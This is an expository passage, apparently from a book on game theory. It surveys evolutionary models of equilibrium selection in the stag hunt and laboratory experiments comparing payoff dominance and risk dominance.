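Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) modeled players who occasionally make mistakes, as did Young (1993) in *The Evolution of Conventions*. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) presents a version of Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model that fits the stag hunt easily.

Suppose 30 hunters each play against all the others in every round. Between rounds, some of them reconsider and choose the best reply to what the other 29 have just done. Each hunter also has a small probability *ε* of doing the opposite of what this best-reply rule prescribes, perhaps because the hunter is experimenting or is new and doesn't know the custom. Without these deviations, the population would settle into one of two conventions, all Stag or all Hare, and never leave it.

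The population leaves the Hare convention only if enough hunters choose Stag by mistake to make Stag a best reply for someone else. That takes more than two-thirds of 29, so 20 hunters have to make the mistake at the same time. Leaving the Stag convention takes mistaken choices of Hare by more than a third of 29, so 10 are enough. For small *ε*, the probability of leaving Hare is of the order of *ε*²⁰, and the probability of leaving Stag is of the order of *ε*¹⁰.

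If each hunter errs 10% of the time, at least 10 of the 30 err in the same round about once in 2,200 rounds, and at least 20 about once in 9 trillion. The population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hares, whichever convention it started with. As mistakes become rarer, the imbalance between these frequencies grows, and the share of time at Hare approaches 100%. Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there in this limit. Here only the Hare convention is stochastically stable.

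In Young's model, each player looks at a random sample of past rounds and plays the best reply to it. If a hunter samples ten rounds, it takes seven mistaken stag hunters in the sample to upset the Hare convention, but only four mistaken hare hunters to upset the Stag convention.

This model can also have separate populations for the two roles, such as buyers and sellers, which connects it to the product rule for players with different losses. Take the earlier game that pays 6 and 1 at A, and 1 and 4 at B. Player 1 prefers A if player 2 has more than a 1/7 chance of choosing it, so the B convention breaks down once mistaken A choices by players in the second role exceed about 14% of a sample. The A convention breaks down most easily through player 2, who switches to B once mistaken B choices by players in the first role exceed 20% of a sample. Fewer mistakes are needed to leave B, so the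 population settles on A, which also has the larger product of deviation losses.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally likely, although people presumably make a mistake less often when it loses them more. Lawrence Blume studied the logit rule, in which the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it sacrifices. In the stag hunt, this favours Hare even more. The first hunter to leave the Hare convention gives up 2, and the sacrifice shrinks steadily to zero as the share of stag hunters rises to 2/3. The first to leave the Stag convention gives up only 1, and the sacrifice reaches zero once a third have left. In a large population, leaving Hare takes only twice as many mistakes as leaving Stag, but the total sacrifice is four times as large.

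### Learners who like or dislike risk

These models assume that players compare average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average with a measure that depends on β, which represents a player's attitude to risk, and ask which convention is then stochastically stable. In games like the stag hunt, one equilibrium has the higher payoff, but the other equilibrium's strategy has the better worst case. For these games, they prove that in a large enough population the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable when β is above a single cutoff, and the safer one when β is below it.

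If all mistakes are equally likely, the cutoff for the stag hunt is a β of about 0.28, where the threshold for Stag falls to 50%. Someone with this β would value an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.5 instead of 2. If β is 1, the threshold is 16%, so about 5 mistakes are enough to leave the Hare convention, while leaving the Stag convention takes about 25. Under the logit rule, the sizes of the payoff differences matter as well as their signs, and the cutoff rises to about 0.42.

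A population of 30 risk-averse hunters therefore favors Hare even more strongly than the basic model implies, and only a clear preference for risk reverses the result. In the version with trampled gardens, no attitude to risk reverses it. The theorem for a single population assumes that everyone has the same β, so it does not cover populations that mix bold and cautious hunters.

### How long the long run is

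If hunters make mistakes 1% of the time instead of 10%, at least 10 of the 30 err in the same round only about once in 4 trillion rounds. At one round a day, a population that started by hunting stag would keep doing so for about 11 billion years, even though Stag is the convention that mistakes can upset more easily. The switch away from stag comes sooner if hunters seldom reconsider, because mistakes can then accumulate over several rounds, but it takes far longer in a larger population.

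Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognised the problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider its layout inefficient, but it has so many users that people switching independently are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines how people play when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else.

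Ellison's solution was to let people interact with only a few neighbours. Imagine the 30 hunters in a circle, each playing only with the two beside them. Hare is the best reply when one neighbour hunts stag and the other hunts hares, so one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make a hunter switch. If everyone starts out hunting stag, one hunter may go for hares by mistake, and a neighbour may react before the first hunter switches back. Each of the two then has a neighbour who hunts hares, so neither returns to Stag. The hunters on either side of them switch next, and Hare spreads from that one mistake round the whole circle.

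Stag cannot spread in this way, because a hunter prefers it only when both neighbors hunt stag. As long as two adjacent hare hunters remain, Hare will return. Leaving the Hare convention therefore takes at least 15 mistakes, one for every second hunter. With a mistake rate of 1%, someone in a circle of 30 makes a mistake in about a quarter of rounds, so the move from Stag to Hare need not take long. The number of mistakes needed for that move does not increase with the size of the circle.

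On a grid where each hunter has four neighbours, it takes two hare hunters to convert a neighbour. If two hunters at diagonally opposite corners of a small square switch by mistake, the other two corners can follow, and the resulting block of four hare hunters is stable. Another mistake at its edge adds another pair. The population is stable after each step, so the mistakes don't all have to happen at once. Weidenholzer reports Ellison's (2000) result that the expected wait on such a grid is of order 1/*ε*², whatever the population size.

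According to *Building Stable Conventions*, if players choose best replies and all mistakes are equally likely, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network, meaning that it wins in the long run. In the laboratory, *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) found that neighbours on a circle eventually reached the risk-dominant equilibrium, while fixed groups quickly reached the payoff-dominant one.

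With three strategies, however, who meets whom can change the long-run outcome. In an example of Young's, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If everyone plays against everyone, the population leaves B only when at least 2/5 of players choose A by mistake. It leaves A when only 3/8 choose C by mistake, because B is the best reply to that mixture of A and C. The long-run convention is therefore B. On a circle where each player has two neighbours, the long-run convention is A. One player choosing A by mistake is enough to start a spread from B to A, while one player choosing C by mistake moves only the nearest players to B, and they then return to A. Local interaction makes the prediction for two-by-two games more believable where people deal with a few neighbours, but results for local interaction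 do not automatically apply to a large market where anyone may meet anyone.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Bergin and Lipman (1996) raise a more basic objection in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If a mistake is really an experiment, its frequency should depend on how well the players are doing. Hunters who all get 4, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to try something else, but hunters who all get 2 might well experiment in the hope of getting more.

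Suppose players make mistakes with probability *ε* in the basin of the Hare convention and *ε*³ in the basin of the Stag convention. If *ε* is 10%, stag hunters err once in a thousand rounds. Leaving Hare still takes 20 mistakes, which have a probability of the order of *ε*²⁰. Leaving Stag still takes 10, but their probability is now of the order of *ε*³⁰, so Stag is stochastically stable. Any exponent above 2 gives the same result in this game. If mistakes were instead a fixed number of times rarer in the Stag basin, even a hundred times, Hare would remain stochastically stable, because a constant factor stops mattering as *ε* shrinks.

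Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that suitably chosen small mistake rates can bring the long-run behaviour of the process as close as we like to any long-run pattern that would be possible without mistakes. One such pattern has the population at Stag with probability 70% and at Hare with probability 30%. The prediction of a unique convention therefore depends on the assumption that mistake rates vary little between situations, not just on the presence of mistakes. Bergin and Lipman do not defend any particular rates, but they argue that theorists should explain why mistakes happen before using them to select an equilibrium.

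The logit rule is one such explanation, and it supports Hare because players lose more by leaving the Hare convention than by leaving the Stag convention. Dissatisfaction is another, and it can support Stag. Both are plausible, and which matters more presumably depends on whether people deviate through carelessness or to look for something better.

Local interaction offers a solution that does not require this choice. On the circle of 30, one mistake can move the population from Stag to Hare, while moving it back takes at least 15. Hare therefore remains stochastically stable unless mistakes in the Stag convention are as rare as *ε*¹⁵. With 300 hunters, they would have to be as rare as *ε*¹⁵⁰. Weidenholzer attributes this argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. The argument works for any given difference in mistake rates if the population is large enough.

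The same reply answers an objection by Kim and Wong, who noticed that adding a strategy no sensible player would choose can reverse the selection. Suppose that each of the 30 hunters could also set fire to the forest. Whatever the other player does, the arsonist gets −300, while the other gets −100 if hunting stag and −200 if hunting hares. If one hunter in the Hare convention lights a fire by mistake, the others average about −5 from Hare and about −3.4 from Stag, so they switch to Stag. Leaving Hare now takes one mistake instead of 20, while leaving Stag still takes 10. On the circle, a fire affects only two neighbours. They may switch to Stag for a while, but they soon return to Hare because of the hare hunters on either side.

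### Copying success

Best-reply learners need to know the game's payoffs. A simpler rule is to copy whoever has done well, and its effect depends on whose results people can see. The players in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original model imitated the strategy with the higher average payoff. Everyone played everyone, so that average included all the failed stag hunts as well as the successful ones, and the population still settled on the risk-dominant convention.

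In 1996, Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo instead let each player meet one random opponent per round. Suppose that two of the 30 hunters in the Hare convention hunt stag by mistake. There is a 1 in 29 chance that they meet, in which case each gets 4 while everyone else gets 2. The others see that stag hunters did best and copy them. The population can leave the Stag convention only if no two stag hunters meet, since any such pair would again get the best result. This takes at least 15 mistakes. Because leaving Hare takes only two mistakes and leaving Stag takes at least 15, Stag is the long-run convention even though it is risk-dominated.

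The hunters who copy the pair don't consider what would have happened if the two had met hare hunters instead. This is a poor way to reason about risk, but it may be fairly realistic. Weidenholzer cites experiments on individual decisions in which people were drawn to options with the highest recent payoff even when the expected return was low.

Imitation can favour Hare when people play with their neighbours. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer studied hunters on a circle who copy the most successful person among themselves and their neighbours. Suppose each hunter plays with the one on either side, and three adjacent hunters take up Stag. The middle one earns 8 in total, but the outer two earn 4 each. The hare hunter next to them earns 5, and the only stag hunter he can see earns 4, so he keeps hunting hare. Stag therefore does not spread, and Hare is the long-run convention.

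With two neighbours on each side, hunters can see further. If four adjacent hunters take up Stag, the inner two earn 12 each. The hare hunter at the edge earns 10, sees a neighbour earning 12 and switches to Stag. Four mistakes are therefore enough for Stag to spread, while it takes at least seven to leave the Stag convention in a circle of 30. In 2008, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer showed that Stag can also spread when people interact only with their nearest neighbours, as long as they hear how others a little further away are doing. In the first example, the hare hunter would then know that the hunter in the middle earns 8.

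### One newcomer in a finite population

Biologists study a related question using the Moran process, a model of natural selection. At each step, one member of a population of *N* reproduces, and its offspring replaces a member chosen at random. Members with higher payoffs are somewhat more likely to reproduce. If a single newcomer with a different strategy appears, its descendants eventually either die out or take over. If payoffs made no difference, they would take over with probability 1/*N*, since every member's descendants would be equally likely to do so.

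*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) separates two tests of a strategy in this setting. The first is whether a lone newcomer's chance of taking over a population of size *N* is greater than 1/*N*. The second is whether that chance is greater than it would be for a newcomer playing the other strategy if the two strategies switched places. When payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and the population is large, the second test is equivalent to risk dominance, and the first is stricter. The first test gives the one-third rule, under which selection favours the newcomer only if its strategy becomes the better one before its share of the population reaches 1/3. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) credits this rule to a 2004 paper by Martin Nowak and others.

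The 1/3 comes from averaging the newcomers' advantage over the whole invasion. Their payoffs count most while they are rare, because every invasion has to get through that stage, and count steadily less as their share of the population grows. The weights decline in a straight line to zero, which makes the newcomers' average share 1/3. When the two kinds of invasion are compared, every stage counts equally, so the average share is 1/2.

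Hare overtakes Stag when exactly a third of the population hunts hares, so in a very large population it is right on the border. For smaller ones, *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) gives the exact form of the rule. If strategy A gets *a* against itself and *b* against B, while B gets *c* against A and *d* against itself, selection favours A replacing B when

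*a*(*N* − 2) + *b*(2*N* − 1) > *c*(*N* + 1) + *d*(2*N* − 4).

For one hare hunter among 29 stag hunters, the two sides of the inequality are 233 and 224, so selection slightly favours Hare. For one stag hunter among 29 hare hunters, they are 112 and 205, so selection works against Stag. A safe strategy with a threshold share of 40% would still be risk-dominant, but selection would not help it replace the other strategy.

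The one-third rule holds for a wide range of processes. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Lessard and Ladret with extending it to a huge number of the models that population geneticists use. But the rule applies only when selection is weak. When selection is strong, a new strategy that does badly while rare almost never becomes common enough to benefit from its basin of attraction. The 2018 paper also describes ways of updating strategies that reverse the rule, so the result also depends on how success leads to imitation.

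### Moving together and choosing partners

So far, we have assumed that each hunter changes strategy alone and has no say in whom to meet. If either assumption fails, Stag has a much better chance.

Avrachenkov and Singh (2015), in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, let a random group of players change their strategies together whenever every member gains. Two hunters who are both hunting hares can then switch to Stag without any mistake, and once there, neither can gain by switching back, alone or with the other. Avrachenkov and Singh prove that the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable in symmetric two-by-two coordination games. Their model assumes that the two hunters can agree to switch and count on each other to do it, which Aumann doubted.

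Hunting stag requires less trust when players can choose where to hunt. In a model by Jeffrey Ely that Weidenholzer describes, players can move between two islands and care about their average payoff. Suppose all 30 hunters live on one island and hunt hares, until one mistakenly moves to the empty island and hunts stag. Anyone who joins that hunter and hunts stag will get 4 instead of 2, so the others follow. One mistake is therefore enough to move everyone from Hare to Stag, while leaving Stag still takes 10. A hare hunter no longer converts the neighbours, because they can move away.

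This depends on the islands having enough room. Anwar limited how many people each island can hold. Applied to 30 hunters, Anwar's condition implies that everyone hunts hares in the long run if each island has room for fewer than 20. If each has room for more than 20, one fills up with stag hunters and those left on the other hunt hares, so the two conventions can coexist indefinitely.

Sanjeev Goyal and Vega-Redondo let players choose their partners, at a cost for each link they set up. In the version that Weidenholzer presents, only the player who pays for a link gets a payoff from it. A stag hunter will not pay to meet a hare hunter, since the meeting yields nothing, but a hare hunter will pay for either kind of partner as long as the cost is below 2. If the cost is *k*, Hare becomes the better strategy only when more than 1/(3 − *k*) of the population hunts hares. This threshold is the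 usual 1/3 when links are free, but it rises to 2/3 at a cost of 1.5, which makes the Stag convention the harder one to upset. If the cost is below 1, the hunters connect to nearly everyone and Hare wins in the long run, but Stag wins if the cost is between 1 and 2.

Links that reduce payoffs only slightly thus favour Hare in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, while free movement between islands favours Stag in Ely's. The difference comes mainly from whether players care about their average or total payoff. Ely's players care about the average, so they would rather have one good partner than twenty mediocre ones. Goyal and Vega-Redondo's players add up their payoffs, so when links take little away, many partners who hunt hares are worth more than a few who hunt stag.

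Skyrms bases his argument for Stag on how people learn whom to associate with. Hunters start by visiting each other at random and return more often to partners with whom they did well. A stag hunter gets nothing from hare hunters and gradually stops visiting them. If hunters learn whom to visit faster than they change strategy, the stag hunters have found each other and are doing well by the time others look for someone to copy. If hunters change strategy quickly, many will have given up on Stag before the stag hunters find each other. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a hare hunter gets 3 from a stag hunter and only 2 from another hare hunter, so hare hunters would seek out stag hunters too, and the stag hunters would need to be able to turn them away.

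## What people choose in two-player stag hunts

In most laboratory stag hunts, players can't choose their partners or send messages. They sit at separate computers, play against a series of anonymous opponents and earn money for their points. If they followed payoff dominance, they would choose Stag whatever the threshold belief. If they followed risk dominance, they would choose Stag when the threshold was below 50% and Hare when it was above.

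Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, pooled ten such experiments with about 2,500 people in 182 sessions. Stag was never risk-dominant in these games. On average, 61% of the players in a session chose Stag in the first round and 37% in the last. Results varied widely between sessions. In 71% of them, at least half the players chose Hare in the last round, but in 18%, at least four-fifths chose Stag.

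Many experimenters conclude that people's choices depend on what happened in earlier rounds, how much better the good equilibrium is, and how much a player gains by choosing the best reply, and that neither criterion determines what people do. The evidence for this is that people behave differently in games with the same threshold belief.

### The first experiments

Cooper and colleagues ran some of the earliest tests in 1990. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) describes the design. Each player had three strategies. Two of them formed a stag hunt, which stayed the same in six of the games. The third was a cooperative strategy that always paid less than another strategy, so no self-interested player should use it. In four of those six games, both players would have earned the most if both had used it. Most players avoided the cooperative strategy, as standard theory predicts, but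 they did not reliably reach the better equilibrium of the stag hunt.

The players without messages in the 1992 study did worse. Their risky choice had a threshold of 80%, and 57% of them took the risky choice in the first round. According to Silva's figures, that share fell to 7% halfway through the 22 rounds and to 3% at the end. This result and early experiments on larger groups persuaded many economists that people usually fail to coordinate on the better equilibrium, and that risk dominance explains why.

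Paul Straub's 1995 experiment is a better test because it varied the threshold. Five groups of ten people each played a different game for nine rounds, with a new partner every round. The thresholds for Stag were 33%, 50%, 67%, 75% and 80%. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) later reanalysed the data in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. By the last two rounds, at least nine of the ten players were choosing Stag in each of the three groups with the lowest thresholds, and nobody was in the other two. Behaviour changed abruptly somewhere between 67% and 75%, rather than at 50%, but the exact location means little because only one group played each game.

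In 2003, David Schmidt and three co-authors used four games, two with a threshold of 50% and two with a threshold of 75%. The games also differed in how much better the good equilibrium was. In the sessions that Dal Bó and colleagues reanalysed, 160 people played eight rounds, always with new partners. Their choices changed with the threshold but not with the advantage of the good equilibrium, a result that favours risk dominance. Yet they chose Stag more than half the time, which Schmidt and his co-authors took as support for payoff dominance.

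| Experiment | Threshold for Stag | Rounds | Stag in first round | Stag in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, 1992 | 80% | 22 | 57% | 3% |
| Clark and colleagues | 75–88% | 10 | 43% | 10% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 75% | 10 | 68% | 48% |
| Straub, four of the five groups | 50–80% | 9 | 53% | 48% |
| Schmidt and co-authors | 50–75% | 8 | 61% | 66% |

These figures, which Silva compiled from the rounds without messages, mostly fit a simple account of learning. In this account, many people start with Stag, perhaps because it offers the highest payoff, then choose it less often if they see that the share of others choosing it is below the threshold. In the 1992 study, that share was 57%, far below the 80% threshold.

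People also take the risk of cooperating more often when they keep the same partner. In an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton that Devetag and Ortmann describe, 60% took it in the first round when they knew their partner would stay the same, compared with 30% when partners changed. Since nobody had experience yet, the difference must come from expectations about later rounds. A player with a permanent partner can accept one bad round to show a willingness to cooperate, and benefit from it afterwards.

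### The strength of incentives

A threshold belief is a ratio of deviation losses, so it doesn't show how large those losses are. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, varied the losses while keeping the threshold at 80%. Each of 192 people played one of three games for 75 rounds, in groups of eight with random re-pairing. In all three games, two stag hunters got 45 each and a lone stag hunter got nothing.

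| Incentives | Lone hare hunter | Both hunt hares | Loss from leaving Stag | Loss from leaving Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Weak | 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

A player who thinks there is a 60% chance of meeting a stag hunter should choose Hare in all three games. Doing so adds 10 points to the player's expected payoff in the first game but only 3 in the last. Battalio and colleagues call the difference in expected payoff between the better and the worse choice the optimisation premium. A larger premium should make people respond more quickly to what others do, since mistakes lose more points and are easier to notice.

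The results fit this prediction. In the game with strong incentives, the share of players choosing Stag fell from 53% in the first round to 31% in the eighth. With medium incentives, it fell from 70% to 55%. A later experiment also used the game with weak incentives, and across the two experiments 71% still chose Stag in the eighth round. Choices moved towards Hare in all three games, but at different speeds. By round 75, the average share choosing Stag across the three games was 24%.

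The risk-dominant equilibrium and the size of the basin of attraction are the same in all three games, so neither can account for these differences. The result fits theories of learning that use a choice rule like the logit rule, in which people choose the better option more reliably when it is better by a wider margin.

The three games also differ in how much Hare's payoff depends on the other player's choice. With strong incentives, Hare pays 35 or 40, so the other player's choice makes little difference. With weak incentives, it pays 12 or 42, and Hare no longer looks very safe. In *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen separated this effect from that of the premium. They measured the range of Hare's payoffs as a fraction of the range of Stag's. In the games above, this fraction is 0.11, 0.44 and 0.67. When they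 held it constant, a larger premium did not change how often people chose each strategy. When they held the premium constant and lowered the fraction, Hare became much more common.

A larger premium still made their players more responsive to earlier rounds and more likely to choose best replies. The finding about the pace of learning is therefore better supported than the claim that strong incentives alone lead people to choose Hare. If an experiment with weak incentives stops after ten rounds, players may still be choosing Stag often because they have not finished learning.

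### Payoffs that change every round

Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio obtained very different results in 2000 by never repeating the same game. Groups of eight played 75 rounds of a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid a fraction *x* of what each player got when both chose Stag, whatever the other player did. A player who chose Stag alone got nothing, so the threshold for Stag was *x*. Each round, the experimenters drew a new *x* between 0 and 1, changed all the payoffs slightly and rearranged the strategy labels, so nobody could form a habit of choosing the same button.

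If the players had followed risk dominance, they would have switched from Stag to the safe choice when *x* passed 1/2. In the first ten rounds, they chose Stag 85% of the time when *x* was below 1/2 and 65% of the time when it was above. In the last ten, these rates rose to almost 100% and about 90%. The players had learned to choose Stag even in most of the games in which it was risk-dominated. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) replicated the main result, finding that when a convention emerged in a series of similar stag hunts, it was the payoff-dominant one.

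Devetag and Ortmann suggest several reasons. Players who cannot rely on experience with one particular game have to look for a principle that covers all the games, and "choose what is best for both" is easy to find. Stag was also risk-dominant in about half the rounds, which gave people plenty of easy successes. The players also knew they would meet the same seven others about ten times each, so they had some reason to build trust. The experiment doesn't separate these influences, and the last is absent from studies in which nobody meets the same partner twice.

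Payoffs also vary from round to round in global games, models in which small private errors about the payoffs lead rational players to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Huyck later helped test this theory directly. The value of the safe choice varied roughly between 100, the payoff of an unsuccessful stag hunter, and 500, the payoff of a successful one. In one version everyone saw the exact value, and in the other each player saw only a private estimate with a small error. Groups of eight played 100 rounds, with each person playing all seven others at once and receiving the average payoff.

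With private estimates, the theory implies that everyone should stop choosing Stag when their estimate passes 300, while payoff dominance implies a cutoff of 500. Excluding a couple of players who chose erratically, individual cutoffs ranged from 289 to 511 with private estimates and from 344 to 504 without private estimates. Play moved towards the payoff-dominant cutoff in both versions, and the errors in the private estimates made little difference. In other two-player global games in the laboratory, more precise private information moved people's cutoffs towards the efficient one, although the theory predicts a move towards the risk-dominant one.

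This is strong evidence against the global-games argument as a description of behaviour. In their comments after the experiment, many players said they began by choosing Stag over a wide range of values and lowered their cutoffs if too few others did the same. This is simpler than a chain of reasoning about each other's estimates. Groups in which many members began with low cutoffs ended with low ones. Players settled on their cutoffs by learning from earlier rounds rather than by reasoning about errors, as the theory assumes they do.

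### Sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues made the most systematic study of what determines the choice. They first combined data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 people in 90 sessions, and looked at the eighth round, the last that all the experiments included. In the two games where Stag was risk-dominant, 100% and 96% of players chose it. Where Stag was not risk-dominant, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions. On this evidence, risk dominance is enough to get people to choose Stag but is not necessary.

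The size of the threshold explained people's choices better than whether it was above or below 50%. More people chose Stag when its threshold was lower, and once Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for this, whether Stag was also risk-dominant made no detectable difference in the eighth round. But results varied widely even among games with a threshold of 80%. Some of that variation came from the matching rules, since people chose Stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more times.

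In earlier experiments, economists had mostly studied games in which the two criteria conflict, and nearly three-quarters of the treatments had thresholds between 67% and 80%. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore designed an experiment with a much wider range of thresholds. Seventy students at Brown University each saw 16 stag hunts on screen at once and made a choice in every one. They played 15 rounds, each with a new partner, and were paid for one randomly chosen game at $35 per 100 points.

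In every game, players got 90 points each if both chose Stag and 60 each if both chose Hare. The games differed in what each player got when their choices did not match. The table gives the share of students who chose Stag in the last round, with the threshold belief in brackets.

| | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone hare hunter gets 85** | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |
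| **65** | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| **45** | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| **25** | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |

Payoff dominance predicted choices poorly in the 16 games, and risk dominance predicted them much better. The good equilibrium was worth the same 30 extra points in every game, so payoff dominance always predicts Stag, yet the share choosing Stag ranged from 9% to 97%. Stag's average share was 80% in the eight games where it was risk-dominant and 22% in the others.

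Dal Bó and colleagues nevertheless conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose Stag. Strictly speaking, this is correct. When a lone stag hunter got 20 and a lone hare hunter 45, Stag was risk-dominant but only 40% of students chose it. When those payoffs were 40 and 85, Stag was not risk-dominant, but half chose it. In the other 14 of the experiment's 16 games, however, risk dominance correctly predicted the majority's choice.

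It does not predict how large the majority will be, or what a particular group will do. In the game at the bottom right of the table, Stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. The students in both sessions had the same payoffs and instructions, so the difference must have come from who took part and what they did early on.

The even split at a threshold of 80% is harder to explain by chance alone. This game has the smallest deviation losses of the 16, 5 points for leaving Stag and 20 for leaving Hare. Similarly weak incentives slowed the decline of Stag in Battalio and colleagues' experiment, and they may have done so here.

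The simple account of learning correctly predicts the direction of change from first-round choices in 13 of the 16 games. The share of Stag started below the threshold in seven games and fell in all of them. It started above the threshold in the other nine and rose in six. Those six started at least 28 percentage points above the threshold. The three exceptions started less than 20 points above it, and differences between sessions matter most near the threshold.

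### One game or many

Showing people 16 games at once affected what they chose. Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions in which students played just one of the games for 15 rounds. They used the game with a threshold of 40%, in which 80% of the original students had finished on Stag, and the game with a threshold of 62%, in which 20% had finished on Stag. In both, Stag was significantly more common when people played the game by itself. In the game with the 62% threshold, it rose to a high level with experience, even though Hare was risk-dominant.

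One possible explanation is that people play it safe when they have a lot to think about, and 16 decisions are more demanding than one. To test this, the experimenters made the single games more complicated by adding three strategies between Stag and Hare. Most people ignored the new strategies, and the balance between Stag and Hare hardly changed. This counts against complexity as the explanation, although a larger table of payoffs may not be as tiring as a long list of decisions.

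The evidence that neighbouring games influenced choices is better. In the first round, students were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to choose Stag in a game when the average threshold of the games next to it on the screen was 10 percentage points lower. By the last round the estimated effect was no smaller, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Mixing easy and difficult stag hunts seems to have helped the players in Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio's experiment, but at Brown, playing many games together reduced the amount of Stag. This may be because people who see all the games side by side notice which ones are dangerous and treat them differently, while people who see them one at a time carry a successful habit from one to the next. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio's players also met each other repeatedly in groups of eight, while the Brown students never met the same partner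 twice. No experiment has yet varied only one of these features.

### The same losses with different payoffs

Best-reply invariance implies that people should choose alike in the original stag hunt and the one with trampled gardens. Ryan Kendall tested this in the laboratory with a similar pair of games. He registered the plan in advance in *Decomposing coordination failure in stag hunt games* (Kendall 2018), including the question of whether people would behave alike in two games that are equivalent under existing theories.

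In both games, a player lost 11 by leaving Stag and 13 by leaving Hare, so the threshold for Stag was 54% and Hare was only just risk-dominant. The optimisation premium was also the same in both, as was the fraction that Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen had found to be important. The games differed in how much better it was for both players to hunt stag than for both to hunt hare. In the first game, each player got 62 rather than 61, a difference of only 1, while in the second the difference was 71.

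Silva reports that in the first round, 64% of players chose Stag in the first game and 81% in the second game. By round 75, the figures were 50% and 88%. In the first game, one session ended with everyone choosing Stag, another with almost everyone choosing Hare, and two with roughly even splits. A gain of one point was evidently too small to give the players a common goal.

Kendall's result contradicts best-reply invariance as a description of what people do, as does Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen's finding that people choose Hare more often when its payoffs vary less. They held the threshold and the premium fixed in that comparison, which also fixed the deviation losses, so only payoff levels can have changed.

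Kendall also had 60 people play 40 different stag hunts without learning the results. The games came in ten sets of four, with the same deviation losses within each set. Payoff levels had a clear effect in five sets, all with thresholds of at least 63%, and no clear effect in the sets with lower thresholds. People apparently need a reason to choose Stag when it is risky, and a much better outcome for both players can provide one.

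*To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) separates the two influences more fully. Participants worked through lists of one-shot games without feedback, so they could not learn from each other. The games varied the players' incentives independently of how much each player's choice affected the other's payoff, and both had a significant effect on choices. Jagau also asked participants what they expected others to do. These beliefs accounted for their reactions to risk dominance and most of their reactions to payoff dominance. Concern for the other player, or a tendency to assume that others think like oneself, seemed to play only a minor part.

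Jagau's evidence helps to resolve the dispute over invariance. It suggests that people mostly choose in line with their beliefs about the other player, but that those beliefs depend on payoff levels. People expect others to be attracted by a large joint gain, which makes it sensible to pursue that gain themselves. Best-reply invariance can therefore be a sound principle for an individual with fixed beliefs and still fail to predict which equilibrium a group will reach.

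Neither criterion reliably predicts what people choose, even when the two agree. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half the participants chose the corresponding strategy. The paper proposes a modified version of risk dominance to explain this. The result suggests that some choices of Stag or Hare may reflect neither of Harsanyi and Selten's two principles.

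### A formula that combines payoff and risk

Silva tries to capture the balance between the two influences in a single number, which he calls relative salience. The first step is to rescale the payoffs so that a successful stag hunter gets 1 and an unsuccessful one gets 0. Let *α* be what two hare hunters then get, and *β* what a lone hare hunter gets. The attraction of Stag's payoff is

*e* / (*e* + *e*^*α*),

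and the attraction of Hare's safety is

*e*^*α* / (*e*^*α* + *e*^(1 − *β*)).

The first expression compares the payoffs of the two equilibria, 1 and *α*. The second compares the deviation losses, *α* for Hare and 1 − *β* for Stag. Economists often use expressions of this form to estimate how likely a person with unknown tastes is to prefer one option to another. Relative salience is the first expression divided by the second, so a value above 1 favours Stag.

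In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.75. The attraction of Stag's payoff is 0.62 and the attraction of Hare's safety is 0.56, which gives a ratio of 1.11. For Kendall's two games, the ratios are 0.97 and 1.38, which fits the even split in the first game and the large majority for Stag in the second.

Across the ten experiments, Silva finds that relative salience predicts last-round choices better than the threshold belief, the optimisation premium or the measure of how much Hare's payoffs vary. A rise of 0.01 in the ratio goes with a rise in the probability of choosing Stag of about 0.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.8 in the last. Most groups settle on Hare when the ratio is below 1, but Stag reliably keeps a majority only when the ratio is above about 1.15.

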